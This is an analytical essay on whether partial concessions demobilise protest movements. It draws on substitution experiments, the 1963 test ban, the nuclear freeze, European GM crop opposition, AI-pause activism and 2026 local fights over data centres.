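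Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tested whether corporate programmes on environmental and social problems reduce support for regulation. They showed a representative sample of Americans a description based on real corporate actions and real bills. According to Queen's University, which hosted a talk on the study, they found no support for the idea. The use of real bills may explain this result. Such bills are often associated with a party, and people who already have an opinion about a bill have less reason to change it because a company has made a pledge.

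Maxwell and colleagues' model is also hard to apply to past cases. Governments sometimes run their own voluntary programmes, offering companies technical help and good publicity for reaching an environmental goal. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that they may do this because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. The historical record would then show a voluntary programme and no tax, just as it would if the programme had prevented the tax.

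Voluntary measures may also delay stronger ones. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models boycotts, self-regulation and law, and in its model self-regulation saves the cost of administering a law but causes delay. A campaign may lose years to a voluntary scheme even if it eventually gets its law, and a ten-minute experiment cannot measure that loss.

### Green funds and a Swiss referendum

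The most realistic test so far took place before a Swiss vote in June 2023 on a law to bring the country's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. Voters had narrowly rejected a previous climate law two years earlier. *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) used the campaign to test whether green investment funds make people feel they are dealing with climate change, and so reduce demand for laws that would. Critics such as Tariq Fancy, a former head of sustainable investing at BlackRock, claim that they do.

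A month before the vote, 2,051 people chose between two real funds for an investment of 1,000 francs, and the researchers made the investment for ten of them. A random group learned that one of the funds was a climate fund, and 76 per cent of them chose it, compared with 30 per cent of those who weren't told. Everyone then read the arguments for and against the law and could donate part of their payout to either campaign.

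People offered the climate fund donated an average of 35.1 francs to the campaign for the law, after subtracting donations against it, compared with 31.2 francs among the rest. This is the opposite of what substitution would produce, though the difference could be due to chance. A similar experiment in Britain also found no substitution, and the two experiments combined showed a small rise in support for climate policy, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026).

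The result is strong evidence against the critics' claim as it applies to offering people a fund, because the researchers registered their plan in advance and measured donations as well as opinions. But only the group offered the climate fund read about the funds' climate performance, which may have reminded them why they cared about climate change and hidden some substitution. Choosing a fund in a survey is also a much smaller step than holding one for ten years and feeling good about it.

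The Swiss also had weeks of argument about the stronger measure, which Hagmann and his co-authors' participants mostly lacked. This may explain why the two results differ, since a sentence or two of extra information was enough to restore support for the tax in the nudge experiments. If so, substitution should do the most damage early on, when few people have heard of the stronger measure and legislators are still deciding whether to propose it. A referendum can't detect that damage because the measure is already on the ballot.

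### When a first step leads to a second

Some campaigners accept weak measures because they expect to build on them. A first law can set up an agency, pay for research and create groups that gain from a stricter law. People may also come to see the problem as the government's responsibility. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends describing small actions as steps towards a larger goal, so people don't mistake them for a full solution.

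American air pollution law began with weak measures and grew stronger. The first federal act, in 1955, paid for research and gave the government no power over polluters. In 1963 Congress added grants for state agencies and limited enforcement powers, and in 1965 it allowed federal standards for new cars. In 1970 it ordered national air quality standards with deadlines. The earlier laws had funded pollution measurements and research on health effects, which made standards easier to write. However, the process took 15 years, and the 1970 act came in the same year as the first Earth Day, when public concern was unusually high. Congress might have passed it without the earlier laws, or passed something like it sooner.

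In 2015 the political scientist Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Science* that subsidies for wind and solar power create companies and workers who then lobby for stricter climate policy. They found that governments with carbon pricing had usually supported renewable energy first. That early support may have helped bring about carbon pricing, or governments that care about the climate may just start with the easier policy.

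In 1978 the United States banned CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in most spray cans. Spray cans were the use ordinary people knew about, and public pressure faded after the ban. A 1980 federal proposal to limit CFCs in other uses, such as refrigeration, was not adopted. The 1963 nuclear test ban, which moved tests underground, likewise removed the part of the problem that people had noticed most.

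The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was also a partial measure, since it required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it committed them to review the limits regularly in light of new science, and it gave chemical companies a reason to invest in substitutes, which would sell better if governments banned CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000. The treaty was not the only cause, because by then scientists had also shown that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

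The spray-can ban was the stricter of the two measures within its own area, so strictness doesn't explain why only the treaty led to further limits. After the ban, nobody had a duty to return to the subject and few people had a reason to. The treaty created both, which made the next round of limits easier to win. In terms of Maxwell and colleagues' model, it lowered the cost of the next campaign. If the residents in the earlier example already had an organisation, data and a review date, pressing for the law might cost them $5 million instead of $20 million. The companies would then have to cut 56 tons instead of 41 to keep them from pressing for it.

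## What became of movements that won part of what they asked?

The campaign against nuclear tests won a treaty in 1963 and then shrank to almost nothing, while testing continued underground. Twenty years later, the American campaign for a nuclear freeze won a symbolic vote in Congress and also faded. European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops won a halt on new approvals in the late 1990s and kept winning restrictions after the halt ended.

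### The 1963 test ban

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the open air (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The wind spread the radioactive dust, or fallout, around the world. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of its crew. By 1959 radioactive strontium was showing up in wheat and milk. Campaigners demanded an end to all nuclear tests, which many hoped would be a first step towards disarmament.

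The best-known American group opposing nuclear tests was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which drew thousands to a rally in New York in 1960. The chemist Linus Pauling released a petition signed by 11,000 scientists from 49 countries, and Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961, picketed and lobbied. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had begun a temporary halt to testing in 1958. Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy* that by late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the halt to continue. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed.

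In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. The US Senate approved it 80 to 19.

Two officials gave protesters much of the credit. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, said that SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling had done more to persuade Kennedy than the arms controllers inside government, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*. Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, cited the "persistent pressure" of leaders and movements throughout the world, according to History News Network.

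The declassified documents that Burr and Montford collected show that Kennedy also hoped a ban would discourage China and other countries from building nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to isolate China. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both men. But American leaders had worried for years about public opinion abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," President Eisenhower told his advisers in 1954. Protest probably does more to explain why both governments wanted some kind of ban than why they agreed on one that summer.

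The treaty was partial mainly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Seismologists struggled to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By the end of 1962 Khrushchev would accept two or three visits a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. A treaty that did not cover underground tests needed no inspectors. It also suited the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, who supported it on conditions that included continued testing.

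Officials had already considered a similar bargain. In January 1959 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed banning tests in the air while allowing them underground until the inspection dispute was settled. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that this was politically impossible because the world would blame the United States for abandoning a full ban. Four years later, after many failed talks, the public greeted much the same deal with euphoria.

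### After the treaty

The organised movement collapsed within months of the treaty. The Student Peace Union had once attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. Boyer also reports that 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1965. Those polls are six years apart, so they don't show how much of the drop came after the treaty.

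Boyer gives several reasons for the decline. The treaty gave an appearance of progress, and people had less to remind them of the danger once the tests moved underground. Officials promoted nuclear power as a benefit of the atom, and nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, who assured people that the weapons would prevent war. Then public attention shifted to Vietnam. By 1969, 63 per cent of Americans listed it among the country's biggest problems, and 2 per cent listed nuclear war. That year SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

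Vietnam can't explain the whole decline, because the Student Peace Union folded almost a year before the major American escalation of February 1965. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. Relations between the superpowers also improved after 1963, which gave people a good reason to worry less regardless of what happened to nuclear testing. The treaty was part of that improvement, so its effect is hard to isolate. It still seems to have produced appeasement among activists and substitution among the wider public. In an interview with Studio C Chicago, Boyer said the treaty and those that followed gave millions of Americans the sense that the issue was "under control".

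The table tracks nuclear testing by adding up the American, Soviet and British figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Tests by the three powers | 1945 to 1963 | After 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| In the air, in space or under water | 455 | 0 |
| Underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| Total | 591 | 1,199 |

Two-thirds of all the tests these countries ever held therefore came after the treaty. Boyer notes that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and the tally gives 229 against 153. But the earlier period includes the temporary halt, when the country held no tests for almost three years. In the last four calendar years without a long pause (1957, 1958, 1962 and 1963), it averaged

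(32 + 77 + 96 + 47) ÷ 4 = 63 tests a year

The United States averaged 46 nuclear tests a year from 1964 to 1968. The 1963 test ban treaty probably didn't speed up American testing, and the higher cost of underground tests may have slowed it a little. But the treaty allowed testing to become routine and continue for almost three more decades.

The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout dropped from about 130 microsieverts in 1963 to about 10 in recent years, according to the reference site Nuclear Power, which draws on United Nations figures. Even the 1963 dose was about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources, but small doses across whole populations add up. Burr and Montford cite an American government study which tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The treaty didn't end fallout, since France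 and China refused to sign and went on testing in the air, China until 1980.

Both sides of the argument about protest can therefore cite the test ban as evidence. Campaigners helped win a binding rule that ended the pollution people feared most, but the rule removed the main reason the public cared, and the weapons programmes continued. The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

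The campaign lost something by accepting a partial ban only if it could have won a full one, and in 1963 it probably couldn't. The partial ban passed the Senate with 80 of 99 votes, 14 more than the two-thirds a treaty needs. Burr and Montford judge that the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to keep testing, could have doomed a treaty by testifying against it. The sceptics have a stronger case about the years that followed, when few people were pressing for a full ban. The treaty's preamble promised further talks on ending all tests but set no deadline. Governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

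### The nuclear freeze

By 1980 fear of nuclear war was rising again, and Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, nearly all American peace groups supported this "freeze", as did mainstream religious, professional and labour organisations.

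On 12 June 1982, a million people gathered in Central Park in New York, according to the Foreign Policy Association (2012). It was then the largest peace demonstration in American history. Campaigners also collected several million signatures and won referendums in nine states.

The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution that August, then passed one in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was non-binding, and the Senate did not adopt it. The House had also added a condition that would end a freeze if the two countries failed to agree on reductions. Later that month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. By the strict definition, the freeze campaign had won a symbolic concession but no policy outcome.

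The movement against nuclear weapons had lost much of its force before the presidential election of 1984. In *Peace Protest and Policy*, the sociologist David Meyer (1993) tries to explain why, starting from the puzzle that public protest against these weapons rose and fell enormously over four decades while policy stayed fairly stable. If so, a protest movement can shrink without winning or losing much.

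Meyer's explanation for the freeze is that American government gives some challengers easy access. Power is divided among Congress, the courts, the states and the president, so a movement can usually find a sympathetic politician, a committee hearing or a ballot to work on. These openings divide its members. Politicians push the more radical ones to the margins and treat a political dispute as a technical matter for experts, while the moderates settle into lobbying and election work. The freeze resolution fits this account well, since a member of Congress could vote for it to please constituents and then vote for the MX a few weeks later.

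This is a form of channelling, but nobody need have planned it, and many of the politicians who took up the freeze sincerely supported it. The peace movement in western Europe, where governments work differently, also shrank after the first new American missiles arrived there in late 1983, which is a difficulty for Meyer. Perhaps both movements would have faded anyway, and American institutions may better explain how the freeze movement declined than why it did.

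Other writers argue that the campaign influenced President Reagan even though it failed in Congress. Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests, makes this case in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023). Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but later said of them, "I'm with you." In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should visit the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. In 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut their long-range ones.

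Harrison estimates that the protests raised the chance of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties by only 5 to 15. Harrison says these are personal judgements made after two to four hours of research on each case. Reagan's private remark to the secretary of state is the best evidence, because he was not trying to please an audience.

The timing makes the larger claim doubtful. Most of the progress came after 1985, when the freeze campaign was already weak and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken over in Moscow. Reagan had also won 49 of the 50 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, so he had little to fear from the movement's voters.

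The 1987 treaty suggests that empty gestures can sometimes turn into policy. Reagan had proposed its main idea, that both sides give up their medium-range missiles, in November 1981, during huge protests in Europe. Many people thought he had made the offer expecting Moscow to refuse it. When Gorbachev eventually accepted, Reagan could hardly back out.

The freeze campaign did not stop what its supporters opposed, at least for some years. The Arms Control Association counts 48 American tests from 1980 to 1982 and 53 in the next three years. In *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024), David Cortright, who had worked for SANE and helped to organise the 1982 rally, points to later victories in Congress over the MX and nuclear testing. Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles in 1985, half what Reagan had wanted, and in 1992 it imposed a halt on tests that still holds. Some of the people who won those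 votes had come through the freeze. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by the 1992 vote, and Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, describes the achievements of antinuclear activists as modest wins that took extraordinary effort.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

From the 1980s, activists in Europe, including the German Green Party, argued that GM crops might be unsafe and asked for stricter rules. Few people took notice until the mid-1990s. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, according to Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023).

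Harrison attributes the sudden change to protest combined with "trigger events", shocks that make people notice a problem. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". The first shipments of GM crops arrived at about the same time, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither the disease nor the cloning involved GM food, but people had just learned that officials could be wrong about what was safe to eat, and activists who had been organising for a decade were ready to connect these events to GM food.

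The protests of the late 1990s were small. Harrison found none with tens of thousands of people. A few activists dressed as superheroes occupied the offices of the seed company Monsanto, others blocked ships, and some destroyed test crops, often at night and without telling the press. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison attributes part of this fall to the crop destruction, because it made trials expensive to guard. But companies also had less reason to test crops they might never be allowed to sell.

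Campaigners had more success with supermarkets than with scientists. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets to shoppers and talked to the press, and in March 1998 the British chain Iceland stopped using GM ingredients. The other big European supermarkets and food manufacturers had followed by the spring of 1999. This cost the shops little, because GM food was hardly cheaper and offered customers no obvious benefit. Governments could also see from it that a ban would annoy few voters. But supermarkets can't have started the political change, because several countries had banned GM products the year before the chain acted.

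European law gave those governments unusual power to block GM crops. A company needed approval before it could sell one, and a country could provisionally ban even an approved crop if it had grounds to suspect a risk. The precautionary principle, which the European Union (EU) had adopted for environmental policy in 1992, supported this approach. It lets authorities restrict something that may cause serious harm before scientists are certain that it does. Opponents therefore only had to persuade governments that the crops' safety was still uncertain, not prove that the crops were dangerous.

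The EU approved no new GM crops after 1998. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The precautionary principle gave these ministers a justification, but it doesn't explain the timing, because it was already in law in the early 1990s, when hardly anyone objected to GM crops. Harrison points out that the United States was more cautious than Europe about many risks from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, so a cautious European culture can't be the whole reason.

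The EU's halt on GM approvals was a real policy outcome, although no law established it. The EU also adopted stricter labelling and tracing rules. The European Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by approving a type of GM sweetcorn for sale as food (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). It made the decision itself because the member states could not agree.

The movement continued after the EU began approving GM crops again. Late in the halt on approvals, surveys still found 70 per cent of Europeans opposed to GM food and crops, according to DW's *EU Postpones Decision on Allowing GM Foods*. After approvals resumed, more than 3,500 regions and smaller areas declared they would not grow GM crops, according to a Friends of the Earth count in Just Food. In 2015 the EU allowed each country to ban GM cultivation without giving scientific reasons, and most did. By 2018 European farmers were growing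 only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. But Europe still imported large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, which shoppers rarely saw on a label.

The halt on GM approvals probably helped the campaign to last because, like the Montreal Protocol with its regular reviews, it left further decisions to contest. Ministers had tied its end to new rules, and each later application for approval gave activists another target. The test ban had offered no such openings. But the GM campaign also won most of what it wanted, and people may find it easier to keep up a campaign that is winning.

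Protest can move policy in a direction that experts think mistaken. Scientists generally agreed that the approved GM foods were safe, as the Pew Charitable Trusts noted, and in Times Higher Education's *Biotech Crops* (2006) the American trade office complained that the halt rested on politics and had shut most American corn out of Europe.

### From GM crops to an AI pause

Harrison studied GM crops to find out whether protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI development within about five years. Both technologies were new, potentially very profitable and controlled by a few powerful companies. Neither had caused a disaster on the scale of the Fukushima nuclear accident. The European campaign against GM crops is therefore evidence that protesters can stop a technology with that much money behind it, and that they may not need a catastrophe or a large crowd to do so.

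In Harrison's view, the most serious obstacle for AI campaigners in 2023 was a lack of political allies. Green parties sat in the French and German governments when Europe turned against GM crops, but no party in power supported an AI pause. Shoppers could refuse to buy GM tomato paste, but they had less leverage over AI companies, which were losing money on products that many people used for free and were building for the long term. One European country's ban on GM crops could push the rest towards stricter rules, while an American state that restricted AI training might only persuade companies to move to another state.

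Harrison concluded that a pause in AI development was possible in the short run but would be hard to win. Campaigners could still hope to make stricter policies respectable or push companies to adopt safety measures. The study advises them to talk about injustice rather than the probability of extinction, to ally with artists whose work companies had used to train AI, and not to sabotage the supply of computer chips.

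One of the study's comparisons has not held up well. Harrison argued that biotechnology companies had probably lobbied harder than AI companies were in 2023, citing more than $140 million of US biotechnology lobbying between 1998 and 2003. A reader of the companion article replied that US technology lobbying came to $957 million in 2023 alone, though only some of it concerned AI.

A more basic difference is that European governments could stop GM crops by doing nothing, because the companies needed permission and a few ministers withheld it. Training a large AI model in 2023 required no permission, so campaigners for a pause needed a new law, which meant overcoming the same resistance to change that defeats most lobbyists in Washington. The closest equivalent to the GM campaign would be one against something that already needs a permit, such as a new building.

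Harrison puts the protests' contribution to the European halt at 30 to 50 percentage points. This estimate is better supported than the one for Reagan, because it rests on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. But no one can observe what would have happened in the late 1990s with mad cow disease and no activists, or with activists and no mad cow disease.

### What three famous cases can tell us

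Like much research on protest, these cases favour famous movements. They mostly leave out campaigns that accepted a small concession and quietly dissolved, and those that won so early that nobody remembers the fight. A reader of Harrison's work raised the second problem, noting that a technology protesters stopped may look in hindsight as if it would have failed anyway. The two omissions bias the evidence in opposite directions, and we don't know which has the larger effect.

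Three cases are still enough to refute a claim about every case. The GM campaign shows that a partial win need not end a movement, and the test ban shows that a movement can collapse soon after winning something valuable. But three cases are too few to estimate how often either happens, or which is more likely for a new campaign.

The three cases also can't establish why the paths differed. A movement may last when the problem stays visible and the concession comes with another decision to fight over. That explanation fits all three cases, but it was drawn from them, so they can't test it. The campaigns also differed in many other ways, including the decade, the countries involved and whether the public had to trust a foreign enemy to keep its word. A fair test would start from a list of partial concessions drawn up before anyone knew what became of the movements that won them.

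## Why has opposition to data centres stopped projects?

Data centres are buildings full of computers, and technology companies are building very large ones to train and run AI. Before building one, a developer usually needs a town or county to rezone the land or grant a permit. American opponents can therefore win if officials withhold approval, much like Europe's opponents of GM crops.

In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated*. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months, and there are now groups in 49 states.

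### Blocked, delayed or cancelled

Data Center Watch is a research group funded by 10a Labs, a research company, according to Exponent (2025). It adds up the publicly disclosed values of projects that stalled or died amid organised opposition, lawsuits or moratoria, which are temporary bans on new approvals. A delayed project may still open, so the combined total doesn't show how much developers gave up building. The group's first report did separate the two. Of $64 billion in projects, opponents had blocked $18 billion and delayed $46 billion. The summary for early 2026 gives no such split. If the proportions were the same, the blocked share of the $130 billion would be

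130 × 18 ÷ 64 = $37 billion

The proportions have probably changed, because outright cancellations appear to have grown quickly. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news site Heatmap, keeps a separate count of only those cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Its figure is the last one in the table, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that about half of it came in July, August and September.

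| Period | What happened to the projects | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | Blocked | $18 billion |
| May 2024 to March 2025 | Delayed | $46 billion |
| All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| January to September 2026 | Cancelled | $260 billion |

These totals probably understate the value of projects in trouble, since only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. They are less reliable as a measure of what opposition caused. Data Center Watch itself warns in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies, because projects also depend on power supply, regulation and the market. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) describes a forecast that power constraints and shortages of grid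 equipment would delay 30 to 50 per cent of the projects planned for 2026. A project that faced local opposition and had no grid connection would be counted as delayed whichever problem held it up.

Cancellations are better evidence, but their causes can also be unclear. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt data centre after protests and petitions. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Data center hate is snowballing* that the company blamed changes to the zoning rules. If residents' complaints prompted those changes, local opposition and the new rules both contributed to the withdrawal.

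Heatmap Pro found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. To know how many of those cancellations the opposition caused, we would also need the cancellation rate for similar projects that nobody opposed.

### The votes of 2026

Opponents have also taken the question to voters. By 4 November 2026, the day after the midterm elections, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres, and 46 results favoured tighter control. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites this count from Ballotpedia, an election reference site. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Its voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

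Some measures did much more than require a hearing. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86 to 14 per cent, stopping a project that was almost ready to build (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026). In Piqua, Ohio, voters approved a ban by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta (WOWO, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*).

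The margins probably exaggerate opposition among the wider public. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55 per cent of Ohio adults opposed building data centres in their communities and 57 per cent supported legal limits (FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)), yet many of the state's local measures passed with more than 75 per cent. Measures reach the ballot where opponents are well organised, often because a developer has already picked a site. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected only 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so their measure did not reach the ballot.

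Most of these votes against data centres won't stop projects that already have their permits. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and those already permitted or being built will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and construction began a few weeks later.

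Some cities acted within days of the midterms. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centres on 10 November, although it had no applications for any. The council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously to extend its moratorium to June 2027. Memphis and Marshalltown, Iowa, which Greenwood also describes, were continuing work they had begun before the election. In October, Memphis's council rejected an 18-month moratorium on a 6-6 tie and passed a 135-day one 7-5. None of the four cities is in a state that voted on data centres in November, so their councils may have been reacting to the national result, to their own residents or to both.

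After the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and the strain on local power and water. Similar industry-wide promises reduced support for regulation in some of the experiments on substitution.

### New York's narrower pause

New York is a test of whether a partial concession ends the pressure. On 4 June 2026, both houses of the state legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The bill would stop the state's environmental agency, for one year, from issuing permits for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more. National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* reports that it would also make large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, require public hearings and make operators buy a growing share of their power from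 renewable sources. The bill would exempt projects already under construction.

On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order instead of the bill. Like the bill, the order paused permits for a year, but it covered only data centres of 50 megawatts or more, while the bill's threshold was 20 megawatts. It also told officials to study the industry's effects and write standards. Her office called the bill complicated and said it would take time to work through, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Based on Reuters' figure of about 750,000 homes per gigawatt, the order's threshold equals the demand of about 37,500 homes and the bill's about 15,000.

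The difference in thresholds may matter less than the standards officials adopt during a moratorium, which, according to the legal news site Mondaq, govern projects long after the pause ends. The bill would write lasting rules into law, whereas the order leaves many of them for officials to propose. But the order is a policy outcome in the strict sense, because the state stopped issuing permits it would otherwise have considered.

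Campaigners kept pressing for the bill. In early August, officials and activists in Rockland County called on Hochul to sign it (News 12, *Calls grow in Rockland for Gov. Hochul to sign Responsible Data Center*, 2026). About 200 people then rallied in Lansing, a town in the Finger Lakes region (*Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026). The New York Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, held four events in one week of November (WRVO, *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event*, 2026). On 2 December, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, spoke at another rally (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

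The campaign had also begun to press Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the US House of Representatives. On 19 November, Gonzalez led a protest outside his Brooklyn office. The protesters wanted him to block a federal bill that they feared would speed up data centre permits and weaken the state's power over water quality, according to El Diario NY's *Vecinos de Brooklyn piden a Hakeem Jeffries frenar la reforma* (2026).

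The order clearly didn't end the pressure, but it may have reduced it. Nobody has compared the number or size of protests before and after July, and a crowd of 200 is small for a state of about 20 million people. The campaign also had the unusual advantage that the legislature had already passed the bill, so campaigners could ask one person to sign it by a known date. The pause expires after a year, so officials will have to decide again.

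The possibility that voters settled for a narrower measure is harder to rule out. Hochul made the moratorium a key part of her re-election campaign and won easily. The research group took her victory as proof that New Yorkers oppose data centres, but it could also mean that the narrower order satisfied most of them.

By late November, New York Governor Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the data centre bill, and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). On 20 November she vetoed the AI warnings bill, which lawmakers had passed almost unanimously and technology trade groups had lobbied against. A large majority in the legislature therefore does not guarantee that she will sign the data centre bill.

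### A veto in Maine

Maine legislators passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, according to *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026). MultiState reports that communities around the country responded to the veto by turning to ballot measures. In November, voters in Maine approved local restrictions, according to *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026).

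Pressure continued both in the state where the governor made a concession and in the one where the governor refused. Opposition was growing almost everywhere at the time, so it is hard to tell whether either decision affected it. In a Heatmap Pro poll that August, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas a year earlier they had been about evenly split.

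New York had fairly little to lose by conceding to opponents of data centres. The state had more than 130 of them, compared with more than 600 in Virginia, and its expensive land and tight power supply had already put developers off. But Maine isn't a centre of the industry either, so this doesn't explain why New York's governor acted and Maine's refused.

### Why local opponents win

The main reason is that the decision belongs to people who are easy to reach. Since the developer is the one asking for a change, delay helps the opponents. The numbers are also small. To force a referendum on rezoning land for a $6 billion project, opponents in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122 valid signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. That was 35 per cent of the city's voters in the last election for governor, which means that only about

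1,122 ÷ 0.35 = 3,200 people

had voted. In November about 80 per cent of voters rejected the rezoning. Few companies have experience of negotiating with an electorate that size, and an industry that can lobby a state capitol has a harder job with hundreds of councils, as Aton (2026) points out in *Coming to a county near you*.

Data centres also give people specific things to object to, including noise, water use and the cost of electricity. Only 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to a survey described in Fortune (2026), but higher electricity bills affect people much further away. Rogelberg reports that in some places a rumour of a project was enough to start a campaign.

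Opposition also crosses party lines. Democrats tend to object on environmental grounds, and Republicans to secrecy, falling property values and the changing character of the area. In South Carolina, Republicans proposed a bill to limit tax breaks for data centres. A council member who votes against a project therefore risks little with either party, while the Piqua recall shows the risk of voting for one. Companies have also made opposition easier. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), the consultancy Carbon Direct's study of 46 cancelled, stalled or withdrawn projects, found that developers tended to negotiate community benefits late in the process.

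Local governments have limited power to stop projects, and some developers have challenged them in court. Hill County, the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium, repealed it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. Another company is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, saying it had already spent more than $11 million relying on a county permit.

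State legislators are also less exposed to residents' anger than councils are. In Illinois, all seven local measures went against data centres in November (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Weeks later, the legislature's negotiations over statewide rules broke down again, with environmental groups, unions and the industry still disagreeing about energy and water (Capitol News Illinois, *Data center inaction*).

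### Do the projects go elsewhere?

A company that loses in one county can apply in another. The data centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. Development was already moving towards places with more available land, such as Louisiana and Texas, according to Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?*. The Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro totals do not show how many cancelled projects reappeared under another name or in another place.

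Total construction is therefore a better guide to the overall effect. Cleanview, which tracks construction with satellite images, found that developers started 8.4 gigawatts of US data centres in the third quarter of 2026, down 28 per cent from a record 11.7 in the second. That was still 55 per cent more than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record (Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*). About 58 gigawatts are under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating.

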